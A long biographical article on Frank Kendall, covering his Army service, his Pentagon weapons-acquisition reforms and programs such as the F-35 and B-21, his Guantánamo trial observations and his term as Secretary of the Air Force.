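# Frank Kendall: Army officer, Pentagon weapons buyer and Secretary of the Air Force

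## Army officer, weapons researcher, Raytheon engineer and lawyer, 1971–2009

Frank Kendall (born 1949) is an American engineer and lawyer who served as Secretary of the Air Force, the civilian head of the US Air Force and Space Force, from July 2021 to January 2025. He was the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer from 2012 to 2017. Before holding those posts, he spent 11 years as an Army officer and eight years in Pentagon research offices, worked for the missile maker Raytheon, and later turned to human rights law.

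### How the United States buys weapons

Nearly all of his jobs involved defense acquisition, the process by which the US military develops, buys and maintains its equipment. First, one of the services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force) states a need, such as an aircraft with a certain range or a missile that can stop another missile. Companies develop the weapon under contract, and the government tests it. If the weapon passes and there is money for it, the service buys it in quantity and maintains it, often for decades. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, a civilian staff above the services, reviews the program throughout and can redirect it. Congress sets the budget, often with detailed directions on how to spend it.

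At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations* (2012), chairman Carl Levin estimated annual spending through this system at roughly $400 billion, on everything from ships to food services. Senator John McCain complained at the same hearing that about a third of the major weapons programs of the previous 15 years had exceeded their original cost projections by as much as half.

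Kendall thinks the services hold the power in this arrangement. In March 2026, in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, he said that no weapon reaches the field until a service wants to buy it. Political appointees can force a program on a service for a while, he said, but the service drops it once they leave. He said this had happened to him more times than he could count, going back to the 1980s. He also criticized the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the committee of officers that approved the services' statements of need. In his experience, its members were there to protect their own services, so they agreed to each other's requests, and the process still came to take a year and a half. By the time of the interview, the council was gone and the Pentagon had largely ended the civilian reviews of new programs, which Kendall had thought useful. The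 outline above therefore describes the system during his career more accurately than the system in 2026.

### Air defense and missile defense, 1971–1988

Kendall grew up fond of model airplanes but was too nearsighted to become a military pilot, according to *Air Force Secretary on Preparing for the Next 75 Years* (2022), an interview in a Military Officers Association of America magazine. He went into the Army instead. In 1966 he started at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute on a Reserve Officers' Training Corps scholarship, then moved after a year to the US Military Academy at West Point, where he graduated in 1971. He earned a master's degree in aerospace engineering from the California Institute of Technology in 1972 and stayed on active duty until June 1982, according to *Frank Kendall*, his official U.S. Air Force biography.

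He spent part of that time in West Germany, commanding a battery of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles along the border with East Germany. He told WBUR's *What big changes inside the Pentagon could mean for U.S. national security* (2025) that his soldiers were always on alert, that their radars showed Soviet and East German planes flying on the other side, and that a massive attack could have come on any day. He also taught engineering at West Point, and in 1980 he earned an MBA from the C.W. Post Center of Long Island University.

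His last Army assignment was as a project officer for ballistic missile defense in Huntsville, Alabama. After leaving active duty, he stayed there as a civilian, first as a systems engineer and then as head of the systems analysis office of the Army's Ballistic Missile Defense Command. He kept his reserve commission, graduated from the Army War College in 1994 and retired as a lieutenant colonel in 1999.

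In April 1986 he moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense as Assistant Deputy Under Secretary for strategic defense systems. Strategic defense meant defending the country itself, above all against nuclear missiles, and Kendall told WBUR that he was responsible for all such programs. As late as 1992, Harold Brown, a physicist and former defense secretary, held that existing technology offered no reasonable prospect of protecting the whole United States from a sophisticated, large-scale nuclear attack.

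### Tactical warfare programs and the hunt for the Scuds

From January 1989 to September 1994, Kendall ran tactical warfare programs as Deputy Director of Defense Research and Engineering. The post covered research and development on conventional weapons. Two years into his tenure, the Gulf War exposed a gap in what those weapons could do.

In January 1991 an American-led coalition attacked Iraqi forces to drive them out of Kuwait. Iraq responded by firing Scuds, old and inaccurate Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Saudi Arabia and Israel. It hoped to provoke Israel into joining the war and so split the coalition. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, at first called the Scuds militarily insignificant, but late in the war one hit a barracks near Dhahran and killed 28 Americans.

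American planners knew of some 30 fixed Iraqi Scud launch sites, but the Iraqis never used them, according to the journalist Rick Atkinson in Frontline's *Atkinson on the scuds*. The Iraqis fired instead from trucks that could set up in minutes, launch, and drive off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* (1992) describes in detail how the coalition hunted these trucks. Satellites detected each launch, and planners marked out "Scud boxes" to narrow the search. By day A-10 attack planes looked for suspicious vehicles on the highways, and by night pairs of F-15E fighters circled, ready to dive below the clouds. Two E-8A aircraft, which the military had rushed out of development testing, could survey the ground by radar from a distance and sometimes directed the fighters to a target. British and American commandos in Iraq used lasers to mark missiles for the aircraft to hit.

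A launcher could get five miles from its firing point in ten minutes. Nobody knew which way it had gone, so a pilot arriving then had to search a circle with a five-mile radius, or about 78 square miles. At a constant speed, the area grows with the square of the delay, so a pilot who took twenty minutes had to search some 314 square miles for one truck that might by then be under a bridge.

Coalition aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992) reported that United Nations inspectors in Iraq after the war found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers. Many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles, and some were decoys made in East Germany, according to Time's *Iraq*.

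The Pentagon replied that the number of wrecked launchers was the wrong measure. Iraq had fired about five Scuds a day in the first ten days and little more than one a day in the remaining 33, so the Pentagon argued that the patrols had at least disrupted the launches. This argument has some merit, because Iraq had not run out of missiles. American analysts believed that it still had at least 250 after the war. But the figures cannot show whether the Iraqis fired less because aircraft were overhead or because they chose to save their stock. Defenders of the campaign also argued that it had driven the launch crews away from their surveyed sites, which is hard to reconcile with Atkinson's account that the crews never used those sites. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, conceded in the official report on the war that the military needed to do better.

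Kendall's conclusion is harsher than Cheney's and has not softened. He told ChinaTalk in 2026 that he did not know of a single engagement in which American forces found a Scud on a mobile launcher and killed it before it could fire. "A truck's a truck," he said. An enemy can hide one, bring it out when his sensors show a clear sky, fire, and hide it again, and better aircraft do not change that. Kendall was speaking six days into the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, and he expected the same pattern there. Air attacks would reduce Iranian launches without ending them, and the remaining launches would be harassing fire that could not decide the war. He thought expensive long-range missiles made sense against a command post, but much less against something that might or might not be a truck with a missile on it. For such targets he preferred cheap guided bombs.

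The Scud hunt failed, but the war was a very one-sided victory, and that victory shaped American assumptions. Kendall has said that the United States took its military dominance for granted from then on. When he left government in 1994, he did not yet consider China a threat of the same order, and this was one of the things that had changed most by the time he returned.

### Raytheon and law school

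In December 1994 Kendall became vice president for engineering at Raytheon, where he directed the company's engineering and internal research until November 1996. Raytheon made the Patriot, the Army's defense against Scud missiles in 1991, and had been through a bitter public argument about how well it had worked, which peaked before Kendall arrived. The Army first claimed that Patriots had successfully engaged more than 80 percent of the Scuds within their reach over Saudi Arabia and more than 50 percent over Israel, then lowered both figures by ten percentage points. A congressional researcher who applied the Army's original method could find only one destroyed warhead. Much of the disagreement was over definitions, since the Army counted a Scud knocked off course as a success and the Israelis did not.

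He then worked for a decade as a private consultant to defense companies, non-profit research organizations and the Defense Department, and sat on advisory boards for the Army and for military intelligence. He also did some venture capital work, where he saw defense buying from the seller's side. A company might have an interesting device, but the services already had a long list of things they wanted and could not afford.

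Kendall entered law school at Georgetown University in the fall of 2000 and received his degree in 2004. In a blog post from Guantánamo Bay, *Guantanamo It All Seems So Normal* (2008), he explained that he went because he thought the end of the Cold War had made it possible to spread the rule of law, and human rights law above all, to other countries. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he was surprised to find himself working largely on violations by his own government. Most of this work was unpaid. He sat on the boards of Amnesty International USA and the Center for Victims of Torture, and chaired the board of the Tahirih Justice Center, which gives legal help to immigrant women fleeing violence. Much later, he appealed to this background when he argued about autonomous weapons.

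### Observer at Guantánamo, 2008

The advocacy group Human Rights First sent Kendall to observe military commissions at the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, in April and July 2008. The commissions, courts of officers with their own rules, tried a few of the prisoners there whom the government classed as unlawful enemy combatants. Congress had written those rules into the Military Commissions Act of 2006 after the Supreme Court struck down an earlier version. Human Rights First attended as an official observer at the Defense Department's invitation (Colson 2008, *Military Commission Trial Observation*).

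He declared his biases at the outset. He admired the people who serve in the military and expected them to behave professionally. He also thought the policies they were carrying out "illegal, immoral and un-American". Of the many defects he saw in the law, he singled out four:

- The government had held nearly all of these men for years without charge or trial.
- A judge could admit evidence that interrogators had obtained by coercion.
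- Defendants, and in many cases their lawyers, could not see classified evidence.
- The officers who judged a case might worry that an acquittal would displease their superiors.

The hearings gave Kendall more practical objections. Ahmed al Darbi, a Saudi accused of buying a boat for an attack on shipping, refused his appointed military lawyer, who was still under orders to defend him. In Kendall's *They Clearly Never Met Any Military Attorneys* (2008), the lawyer wonders whether he will have to sit through the trial like a potted plant. Ibrahim al Qosi, a Sudanese whom prosecutors described as a bodyguard and driver for Osama bin Laden, appeared the next day. His new lawyer had never been able to speak with him. She could send one written note a day, which guards read to him, and they reported his answers orally. When she asked for a meeting, the judge replied that the court had neither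 the authority nor the wish to change the security procedures. In *I Will Leave in Your Hands the Camel and All That It* (2008), Kendall thought the judge could simply have halted the case until someone arranged access. He also noticed that nobody was making an audio recording, although the translation was poor and any conviction was sure to be appealed.

Kendall still wanted the prisoners tried. He had lost a business colleague on one of the hijacked planes and wrote that he had no problem with bringing al Qaeda to justice. He wanted the government to use civilian courts, which had already convicted terrorists, or ordinary courts martial. On April 9 he still allowed that a fair commission system was possible. Within days, he wrote in his first *Report from Guantánamo* (2008), an article for the legal news site Jurist, that success under the 2006 act was "probably not even possible".

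In July he watched a week of hearings in the case of Salim Hamdan, bin Laden's driver, whose earlier lawsuit had ended the first commissions. The Supreme Court had just ruled that Guantánamo prisoners could challenge their detention in federal court, but had not decided which other constitutional rights they had. Hamdan's lawyers claimed a series of rights, including protection against retroactive punishment. They argued that conspiracy and material support for terrorism, with which he was charged, had not been war crimes before 2006. The judge, Navy Captain Keith Allred, accepted Congress's view that the conduct had already been criminal in some form. On equal protection and trial by jury, he weighed six factors and found that all of them went against Hamdan. They included Hamdan's citizenship and status, where he was captured, and whether it would be anomalous to give an unlawful combatant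 more rights.

Kendall replied in his second *Report from Guantánamo* (2008) that the system relied on circular reasoning. The executive branch places a man in a class of bad actors, a judge from the same branch agrees, and his membership of that class becomes the reason to deny him the protections he would need to contest it. Kendall asked whether Americans would accept such a system if a foreign power applied it to them. He wanted fixed rules for anyone in US custody instead of a test that a judge could weigh case by case.

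Later events partly supported Kendall's objections. The commission convicted Hamdan of material support in August 2008. Prosecutors had sought life in prison, but he received five and a half years, and with credit for time served the sentence was due to end that December (Human Rights Watch 2008). Officers who feared their superiors would be unlikely to give so lenient a sentence, which is evidence against the last of Kendall's four objections. His objection about retroactive crimes held up better. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction because material support had not been a war crime when Hamdan acted. Al Qosi pleaded guilty in 2010.

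### The 2009 nomination

By the time of the Guantánamo trips Kendall was also managing partner of Renaissance Strategic Advisors, a defense and aerospace consulting firm. That work drew some criticism when President Obama nominated him in 2009 as deputy to the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer. The Washington Times (2009) reported that he had received $75,000 in the previous year from SAIC, a large defense contractor, and $8,500 from a smaller one, and that he had declined to name six other private clients on his ethics form. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said this raised a red flag because the administration had promised to keep contractors at a distance. The White House said Kendall had not lobbied for any client and would stay out of decisions that affected them.

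Ethics rules allowed nominees to withhold some names, and Bruce Green, a law professor at Fordham, defended the practice. But Green said Kendall could have disclosed how many of the six were defense contractors without breaking any confidence, which seems a fair criticism. Senators had not raised Kendall's industry ties at his confirmation hearing in October, where McCain praised his broad experience. Kendall returned to the Pentagon in March 2010.

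## Running the Pentagon's weapons buying, 2010–2017

Kendall spent his first year and a half back at the Pentagon as principal deputy to Ashton Carter, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics. When Carter became Deputy Secretary of Defense in October 2011, Kendall took over as acting Under Secretary. The Senate confirmed him in May 2012, and he stayed until the Obama administration left office in January 2017.

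In *The Acquisition Implications of the DOD Strategic Guidance* (2012), a February speech at a Washington research institute, Kendall said that Senate confirmation might take months more and that he would do what he thought right in the meantime. He also said that major weapons programs accounted for less than a quarter of the Pentagon's spending on outside contractors. His staff also oversaw research, maintenance and supply, military bases, energy use, nuclear, chemical and biological matters, and contracts for services such as computer support and aircraft upkeep.

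Kendall had the most power over the big programs at their milestones, when they needed permission to begin detailed development or production. As Under Secretary, he could refuse permission or attach conditions.

### Better Buying Power

Carter and Kendall started Better Buying Power, a set of purchasing reforms, when they saw that defense budgets would stop growing. Carter ordered 23 changes in the Department of Defense's *Better Buying Power* (2010), a memorandum to the people who manage Pentagon purchases.

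One of them required an affordability cap for each new program, because the services had started programs they could not afford to finish. Kendall explained the method with armored vehicles. Planners first estimate how much the Army can reasonably expect to spend on such vehicles over the life of the new one. If the Army owns 15,000 and wants to replace 2,000, they subtract what it will need for the other 13,000. The remainder is the most the new vehicle may cost, and if the design exceeds that, the Army has to give up some performance. The Navy had already done something similar with its next missile submarine, and had cut the estimated average price by 16 percent by trimming its requirements.

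Kendall said the exercise was a revelation to the Army's budget planners when they applied it to a planned troop carrier, the Ground Combat Vehicle. The Army canceled the vehicle anyway in 2014.

"Should-cost" targets applied to programs already under way. The Pentagon budgets for a program using an independent estimate based on what similar programs cost in the past. Carter thought these estimates were self-fulfilling, because everyone expected the manager to spend the whole budget. He told managers to go through each element of cost, work out what the program should cost if they ran it well, and aim for that.

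Suppose the independent estimate for a batch of missiles is $100 million. The manager finds $3 million of duplicated testing and $5 million of excessive overhead, and sets a should-cost target of $92 million. If the batch costs $95 million, the manager has missed the target, but the service has $5 million to spend on something else. Carter wanted savings of a few percent a year. The Pentagon expected to sign about $2 trillion in contracts over five years, so 3 percent would have been $60 billion.

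Some of the real savings were modest. The program that turns old F-16 fighters into target drones reported saving about $46 million, mostly by trading barely worn engines for older ones that still had enough life left for a drone.

Kendall thought the harder problem was the habit of spending money to avoid losing it. A fighter pilot had told him that every September his unit flew just to burn its remaining fuel, because otherwise its budget would shrink the next year. Kendall had also objected when Pentagon officials proposed taking money from programs that were slow to commit it, because this would reward managers for spending fast.

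The reforms also changed what companies could earn. Carter made the fixed-price incentive contract the usual starting point for early production. For example, the government and a company might agree on a target cost of $100 million and a profit of $10 million. If the work costs $110 million, each side bears half of the extra $10 million, and the company's profit falls to $5 million. If the work costs $90 million, the profit rises to $15 million. The government never pays more than $120 million in total, so the company loses money if the work costs more than that.

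Kendall was warier of fixed prices for development, where a company may have to invent something before anyone knows what it will cost. He wanted stable requirements, mature technology and an experienced contractor that could absorb an overrun and had a business reason to do so. Boeing's fixed-price contract to develop the KC-46 tanker shows the risk of proceeding without those conditions. By 2016 Boeing had recorded losses of about $1.7 billion. The contract spared taxpayers those losses, but the tanker still ran late while Boeing corrected design and manufacturing faults.

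Carter and Kendall considered competition the best incentive. When a supplier left the market and the price of a destroyer's main gears more than tripled, the shipbuilders passed the cost on to the Navy. The Navy then bought the gears itself through an open competition, saving more than $400 million across nine ships.

The three versions of the reforms differed mainly in emphasis. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better Buying*, Kendall described the first as concerned with good practice and cost. The second, which he introduced in November 2012, put more weight on the professionalism of the workforce. It kept the first version's aims of affordable programs, better incentives and less unproductive bureaucracy, which ASMC's *DoD Issues Better Buying Power 2.0 Implementation Guidance* lists among the second version's seven focus areas. The third came in April 2015, and its main aim, according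 to Defense News' *Pentagon Begins Better Buying Power 3.0* (2015), was to keep the American technical lead over rivals such as China.

The Lexington Institute, a think tank with defense-industry funding, saw little progress from one version to the next. In *BBP 2.0 Mostly Old Whines In A New Bottle*, it praised Kendall for telling his workforce that its first duty was to think, but dismissed much of the rest as familiar Pentagon complaints.

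### What happened to costs

Kendall kept a sign outside his door that read "In God we trust; all others must bring data." In 2012 he admitted that he could not easily find out whether the Pentagon was buying better or worse than it had ten years earlier. From 2013, his office published an annual report to answer that question.

The best-known result is in the fourth report, the Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2016). Annual cost growth on major contracts in development and early production fell from 9 percent in fiscal year 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, the lowest in 30 years. Both figures are five-year averages adjusted for inflation, so the 2011 figure mostly describes the years before the reforms. They include both overruns and added work, but leave out most contracts for full production.

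Kendall credited Better Buying Power with the fall in annual contract cost growth, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Acquisitions Performance Best in 30 Years*. After allowing for the budget climate, his own analysts found a drop of almost two percentage points since 2012, well under half of the headline fall. They were also judging their boss's policy, since Davis and Antón, who published *Annual Growth of Contract Costs for Major Programs* (2016), a study of the same measure, worked in an office under Kendall.

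Other figures in the 2016 report were less flattering:

- Weighted by program size, development budgets stood 49 percent above their original baselines at the median, up from 45 percent a year earlier. The report blamed older programs, the F-35 fighter among them, whose costs had risen before 2010 and then held steady.
- The median delay of active programs had grown from about 4 percent of the planned schedule to about 15 percent since 2009, although long programs slipped much less.
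- New weapons did no better in operational tests than before.
- The share of contract money that companies had to compete for was falling.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gave a mixed assessment. Its *Defense Acquisitions* (2017) examined 78 major programs with a combined cost of $1.46 trillion. Of their $484 billion in cost growth, $476 billion was at least five years old, which supports Kendall's claim that things had improved. The 19 newest programs had become $3.4 billion cheaper in a year, but the portfolio as a whole had become $9.4 billion more expensive, and GAO judged that the progress since 2010 had "flattened out". Programs reported $23.6 billion in should-cost savings but could not tell the auditors exactly where $11 billion of it had gone, which makes the savings hard to check.

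A study by David McNicol of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, gives a deeper reason to be careful about the credit. *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)* (2022) compares 156 completed programs. Among those that began between 1987 and 2009, unit costs grew by an average of 37 percent if the program started when money was tight, and by 2 percent if it started when money was plentiful. McNicol attributes the difference to competition for funds. When funds are scarce, a manager has a strong motive to promise an unrealistically low price, and senior officials have a motive to accept it because they can't otherwise fit everything they want into the budget. He found that reforms in 1969 reduced cost growth, but that the many later policy changes had no measurable further effect.

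McNicol's data stop in 2009, so they do not test Better Buying Power. Kendall's programs began after Congress cut planned defense spending in 2011, in the same conditions that had produced the worst overruns before. His office had reported this pattern in the Department of Defense's *Performance of Defense Acquisition System* (2015), which found that unit costs grew about 30 percent in programs begun in years of tight budgets and 10 percent in others. The office warned officials not to leave large overruns to their successors. Any such overruns in Kendall's programs would not have appeared by 2016, so a test would need later data. The evidence supports a modest improvement in contract management, but it does not show whether the programs he started were priced more honestly than earlier ones.

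### The F-35

Kendall inherited the Pentagon's largest program, the F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin was building in separate versions for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. The services planned to buy 2,443 of them for about $379 billion. By 2010, the estimated average price had risen from $50 million at the start of the program to $92 million, both in 2002 dollars.

Much of the trouble came from concurrency, the practice of producing a weapon in quantity before finishing its development and testing. It can save years if the design is sound. But if a test aircraft cracks after the factory has already built 50 others, mechanics have to open up and repair all 50, and the factory keeps making the faulty part until engineers redesign it. In late 2011 Vice Admiral David Venlet, who ran the program, said testing had revealed so many potential cracks that production should slow down.

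In his February 2012 speech, Kendall said that putting the F-35 into production years before its first test flight was "acquisition malpractice". Officials had assumed that modern design tools and simulations were good enough that testing would find few problems. Kendall said this "was wrong and now we're paying the price", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He went on to say, in effect, that what was done was done. Time objected, arguing that no threat had justified the rush and that the services should have improved their older fighters while they waited.

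Kendall's complaint was right in substance, though too strong if taken literally. An F-35 first flew in December 2006, and the government ordered the first production aircraft the following year. But the aircraft that flew in 2006 predated a major redesign to save weight. The redesigned Air Force version did not fly until November 2009, when Lockheed already had several batches on order.

Kendall did not oppose concurrency on principle. He liked to tell a story about his first congressional hearing, in 1980, when a staff member held up a schedule and spoke passionately about concurrency. Kendall could no longer remember whether the man was for or against it, and he said the Pentagon had been for and against it four or five times since.

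In August 2011, as his first step on the F-35, Kendall required Lockheed to bear a "reasonable" share of the cost of design changes and repairs from the fifth production batch on, according to an article in the Congressional Record (2011). The government had covered those costs for the first four batches. During the negotiations, Lockheed complained that the government was refusing to reimburse it for parts it was buying in advance. That autumn Kendall had a small team review how much risk remained in the design. The team found no flaw serious enough to stop production, but had little confidence that the design was stable.

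Kendall then froze production at around 30 aircraft a year for two years. Lockheed could increase production as planned once the design was stable. A freeze makes each aircraft more expensive because the factory's fixed costs are spread over fewer of them. Stopping the line altogether would have cost even more and left the services with nothing to replace their aging fighters.

The F-35 program recovered. Yearly American orders more than doubled, from about 30 aircraft to 68 in fiscal year 2016. The Air Force declared its first F-35s ready for combat in August 2016, and the price of its version fell below $100 million in early 2017. Nobody can say how much of this came from the freeze, because larger batches and a more experienced workforce would have lowered the price anyway. Kendall did not end concurrency, and Lockheed had already delivered nearly a thousand aircraft when the Pentagon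 formally approved full-rate production in March 2024.

### OCX and the B-21

His record on other programs was uneven. Raytheon, his former employer, was developing OCX, the ground system for controlling newer GPS satellites. In December 2015 Kendall said he might offer the work to other companies. He and the Secretary of the Air Force also began reviewing the program every quarter with Raytheon's chief executive. In June 2016 OCX's costs nevertheless grew past the level at which the law requires the Pentagon to cancel a program or justify it to Congress. The Pentagon kept the program on a revised plan.

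The B-21 stealth bomber had a better start. Robert Gates, the defense secretary until 2011, had set a cap of $550 million per aircraft in 2010 dollars. When the Air Force chose Northrop Grumman to build it in October 2015, the independent estimate was $511 million. The contract followed Kendall's general advice that the government should pay the company's costs for development, with incentives, but fixed prices for the first production batches. In January 2024, Northrop announced a loss of about $1.6 billion on those batches.

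### The third offset strategy

When Kendall returned to the Pentagon in 2010, China's military modernization alarmed him, and he spent much of his tenure warning Congress about it. China was building large numbers of accurate missiles that could reach American air bases and aircraft carriers in the western Pacific. The Pentagon responded with what became known as the third offset strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced in November 2014. The United States had offset the larger Soviet army with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and with stealth aircraft and guided weapons from the 1970s. It now needed a third advantage, and Deputy Secretary Robert Work expected to find it largely in autonomy, meaning machines that carry out tasks without constant human direction.

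Kendall's office organized the search for the technology. His formula was range, quantity at affordable cost, and autonomy. Range would let American forces fight from beyond the reach of most Chinese missiles. Quantity would stop an enemy from winning by destroying a few very expensive aircraft or ships. Autonomy would support both, because a force cannot supply a pilot for every cheap aircraft, and an enemy can jam the radio links that remote operators depend on.

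In January 2015 he announced a program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to build experimental aircraft for a future fighter. He also commissioned the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to study autonomy across the military. In 2016 the board urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, but warned that operators needed good reasons to trust autonomous systems and that adversaries would use them too.

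Most of this had gone no further than prototypes when Kendall left. In his 2016 report, he conceded that experimental prototypes were necessary but did not give the services anything they could buy in quantity, and that too few new programs were on the way. He returned to the same ideas as Secretary of the Air Force, when he bought uncrewed jets, and in a 2026 book.

### Directive 3000.09

Carter signed Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not specify what level is appropriate. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop" who approves each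 attack, though many people believe it does.

The main safeguard was a special review. A service needed approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before it began formal development of most lethal autonomous weapons, and again before it fielded them. As Under Secretary for Acquisition, Kendall had to approve these weapons at both stages. The directive exempted some weapons, including defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision when an attack comes too fast for a person to approve each shot.

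The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023. Kendall's old post no longer existed by then, and the new version divided its vote between two successors. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering now votes before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment votes before fielding. A June 2026 order called for another update.

### Congress splits the office

Senator McCain, who became chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2015, wanted to break up the acquisition office. He and his allies thought it had grown too large and its staff cared more about following rules than about new technology. They also wanted the services to answer for their own programs. Congress had already begun to move decisions to the services, and Kendall handed them authority over 28 major programs between July 2015 and September 2016.

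In 2016 the committee proposed abolishing his position, according to ExecutiveGov. Inside Defense reported that he hoped the evidence of improvement in his performance report that year would make lawmakers hesitate. In the report's foreword he wrote that there was no "acquisition magic", and that most attempts to legislate it had added bureaucracy or encouraged excessive risk. He made the same case for patient professional work in *Getting Defense Acquisition Right* (2017), a collection of his articles.

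Congress went ahead with the split in December 2016, and it took effect in February 2018. One Under Secretary would develop new technology, and another would buy weapons and keep them running. Kendall objected that this left nobody in charge of a weapon throughout its life. His objection is strongest for the handover from prototype to production, where his own efforts had often stalled. McCain's side could answer that prototypes had stalled even though one official had held both jobs for decades.

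## Secretary of the Air Force, 2021–2025

Kendall returned to private work after he left the Pentagon in January 2017. His official U.S. Air Force biography lists a seat on the board of Leidos, a defense and technology contractor, and a fellowship at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He held both from July 2017 to July 2021. He also wrote a secret study of future warfare for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and consulted for Northrop Grumman, the builder of the B-21.

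### Confirmation and recusals

President Biden nominated him as Secretary of the Air Force in April 2021. Responsible Statecraft (2021), a magazine that favors a more restrained foreign policy, reported from his financial disclosure that he had received $702,319 from Northrop under a contract worth $300,000 a year. Leidos paid him about $125,000 in cash and $155,000 in stock a year, and he held at least $500,000 of its shares. Kendall said he would end both relationships. The magazine objected that contractors were enriching people who had made purchasing decisions and might make them again. Kendall had made such decisions as Under Secretary, when he approved the plan for the B-21 and the first stage of a missile program that Northrop later won. The payments do not show that he had favored anyone.

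Three senators reportedly placed holds, which delay a vote, on Kendall's nomination. Gary Peters of Michigan wanted to know why the Air Force had preferred a base in Arkansas to one in his state for training foreign F-35 pilots. Mike Lee of Utah would not confirm that he had placed a hold. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wanted stricter limits on people moving between jobs at the Pentagon and its contractors.

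Warren lifted her hold in July. According to Breaking Defense's *Warren Lifts Kendall, Shyu Holds; Pushes Four-Year Revolving Door Rule*, a congressional aide said Kendall had agreed to recuse himself from decisions on former clients for four years rather than two, and to seek no waiver. Military.com's *Warren Extracts Agreement for Nominees to Refuse Defense Industry Work* (2021) instead described the pledge as a promise to avoid the defense industry for four years after leaving office. He may have promised both. He did extend the recusals in practice, because he was still staying out of Northrop decisions in November 2023, more than two years into the job.

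Peters relented after the Air Force promised the base in his state another mission. The Senate confirmed Kendall by voice vote on July 26, 2021, and he took office two days later.

The recusal covered both the B-21 bomber and Northrop's Sentinel, the planned replacement for the country's land-based nuclear missiles, according to TWZ's *Sentinel ICBM “Struggling,” Keeping On Track Will Come At A Cost* (2023). Kendall therefore had no vote on either program. "I get to watch and hope for the best," he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Sentinel ICBM ‘Struggling’ Due to Complexity, Kendall Says*. In January 2025, however, he said he had asked industry how many more B-21s it could build and at what cost. That is hard to reconcile with the recusal, unless he regarded it as only a request for information.

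### The seven operational imperatives

Kendall summed up his priorities as "China, China, China". He had everyone at headquarters put a sticker on their computers saying that war with China, or possibly Russia, was not unlikely and could come at any time. He argued that even a 5 or 10 percent chance of such a war was enough to justify planning for it.

In his first months he set the Air Force and Space Force seven problems to solve, which he called operational imperatives. U.S. Air Force's *Kendall details ‘Seven Operational Imperatives’ & how they forge the Future Force* gives some of his reasons. Aircraft were about 30 years old on average and too often unfit to fly, and the Space Force had inherited satellites from a time when nobody could attack them. Each imperative addressed a weakness that a war over Taiwan would expose:

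- Space. American forces depended on a few valuable satellites, and Kendall wanted networks that could lose some and keep working.
- Battle management. Commanders had to turn data from many sensors into orders quickly enough to use it.
- Air dominance. The Air Force had to decide what would fly alongside the successor to the F-22 and F-35 fighters.
- Moving targets. An invasion would put a great many ships and vehicles in motion at once, and the Air Force had to find and hit them at that scale.
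- Bases. Chinese missiles could reach the airfields that American fighters would use.
- Long-range strike. The B-21 needed other aircraft and weapons to support it.
- Readiness. Both services had to be able to go to war at short notice against an equal.

Temporary teams of engineers and operators worked on each problem. The engineers could assess the feasibility and cost of a proposal, and the operators could judge whether it would help in combat. The proposals then had to compete for money in the ordinary budget.

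When Kendall set the imperative on bases, the Air Force already planned to scatter its aircraft over many small airfields so that China would have more targets to hit. In CSIS's *A Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2025), the transcript of a think-tank event a week before he left office, Kendall said dispersal alone was not enough. Europe has plenty of airfields, but the Pacific has few, and no roads connect its islands, so fuel and missiles have to arrive by sea or air. He wanted a mix of dispersal, hardened shelters, deception and missile defense. He recalled basing as probably his largest request under the imperatives, and said significant money for it finally came in 2024.

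That was more than two years after he had begun. He told a think-tank audience in January 2022 that these problems were "already upon us", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Kendall Outlines ‘Operational Imperatives,’ Choices During Think Tank Appearance*. The budget process moved more slowly, and Congress delayed it further by passing temporary budgets that mostly held spending to the previous year's plans. When Kendall left, he said he was proudest of having created a sense of urgency, which is hard to measure.

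### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The specific decision that pleased Kendall most was to buy Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. The program put into practice the autonomy and affordable numbers he had sought under the third offset strategy. He gave the order in the fall of 2021 and told the Air Force that it would buy the aircraft in quantity and put them in regular units, not just experiment with them.

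Suppose a pilot flies with two uncrewed jets. One goes ahead with its radar on, which reveals its position, while the pilot stays farther back with the fighter's radar off. The other carries missiles and fires at a target the first finds. The pilot directs the formation, and software flies the uncrewed jets. If the enemy shoots one down, the Air Force loses a relatively cheap aircraft and nobody dies. Kendall wanted designers to spread sensors and weapons across the formation because a jet that carries everything soon costs as much as a fighter.

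In March 2023 Kendall had planners assume a fleet of 1,000 drones, two for each of 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s. He wanted each drone to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35, or about $20 million to $27 million at roughly $80 million per F-35. The whole fleet would then cost about as much to buy as 250 to 330 F-35s. By January 2025 he was speaking more modestly of a couple hundred drones or more in the next few years.

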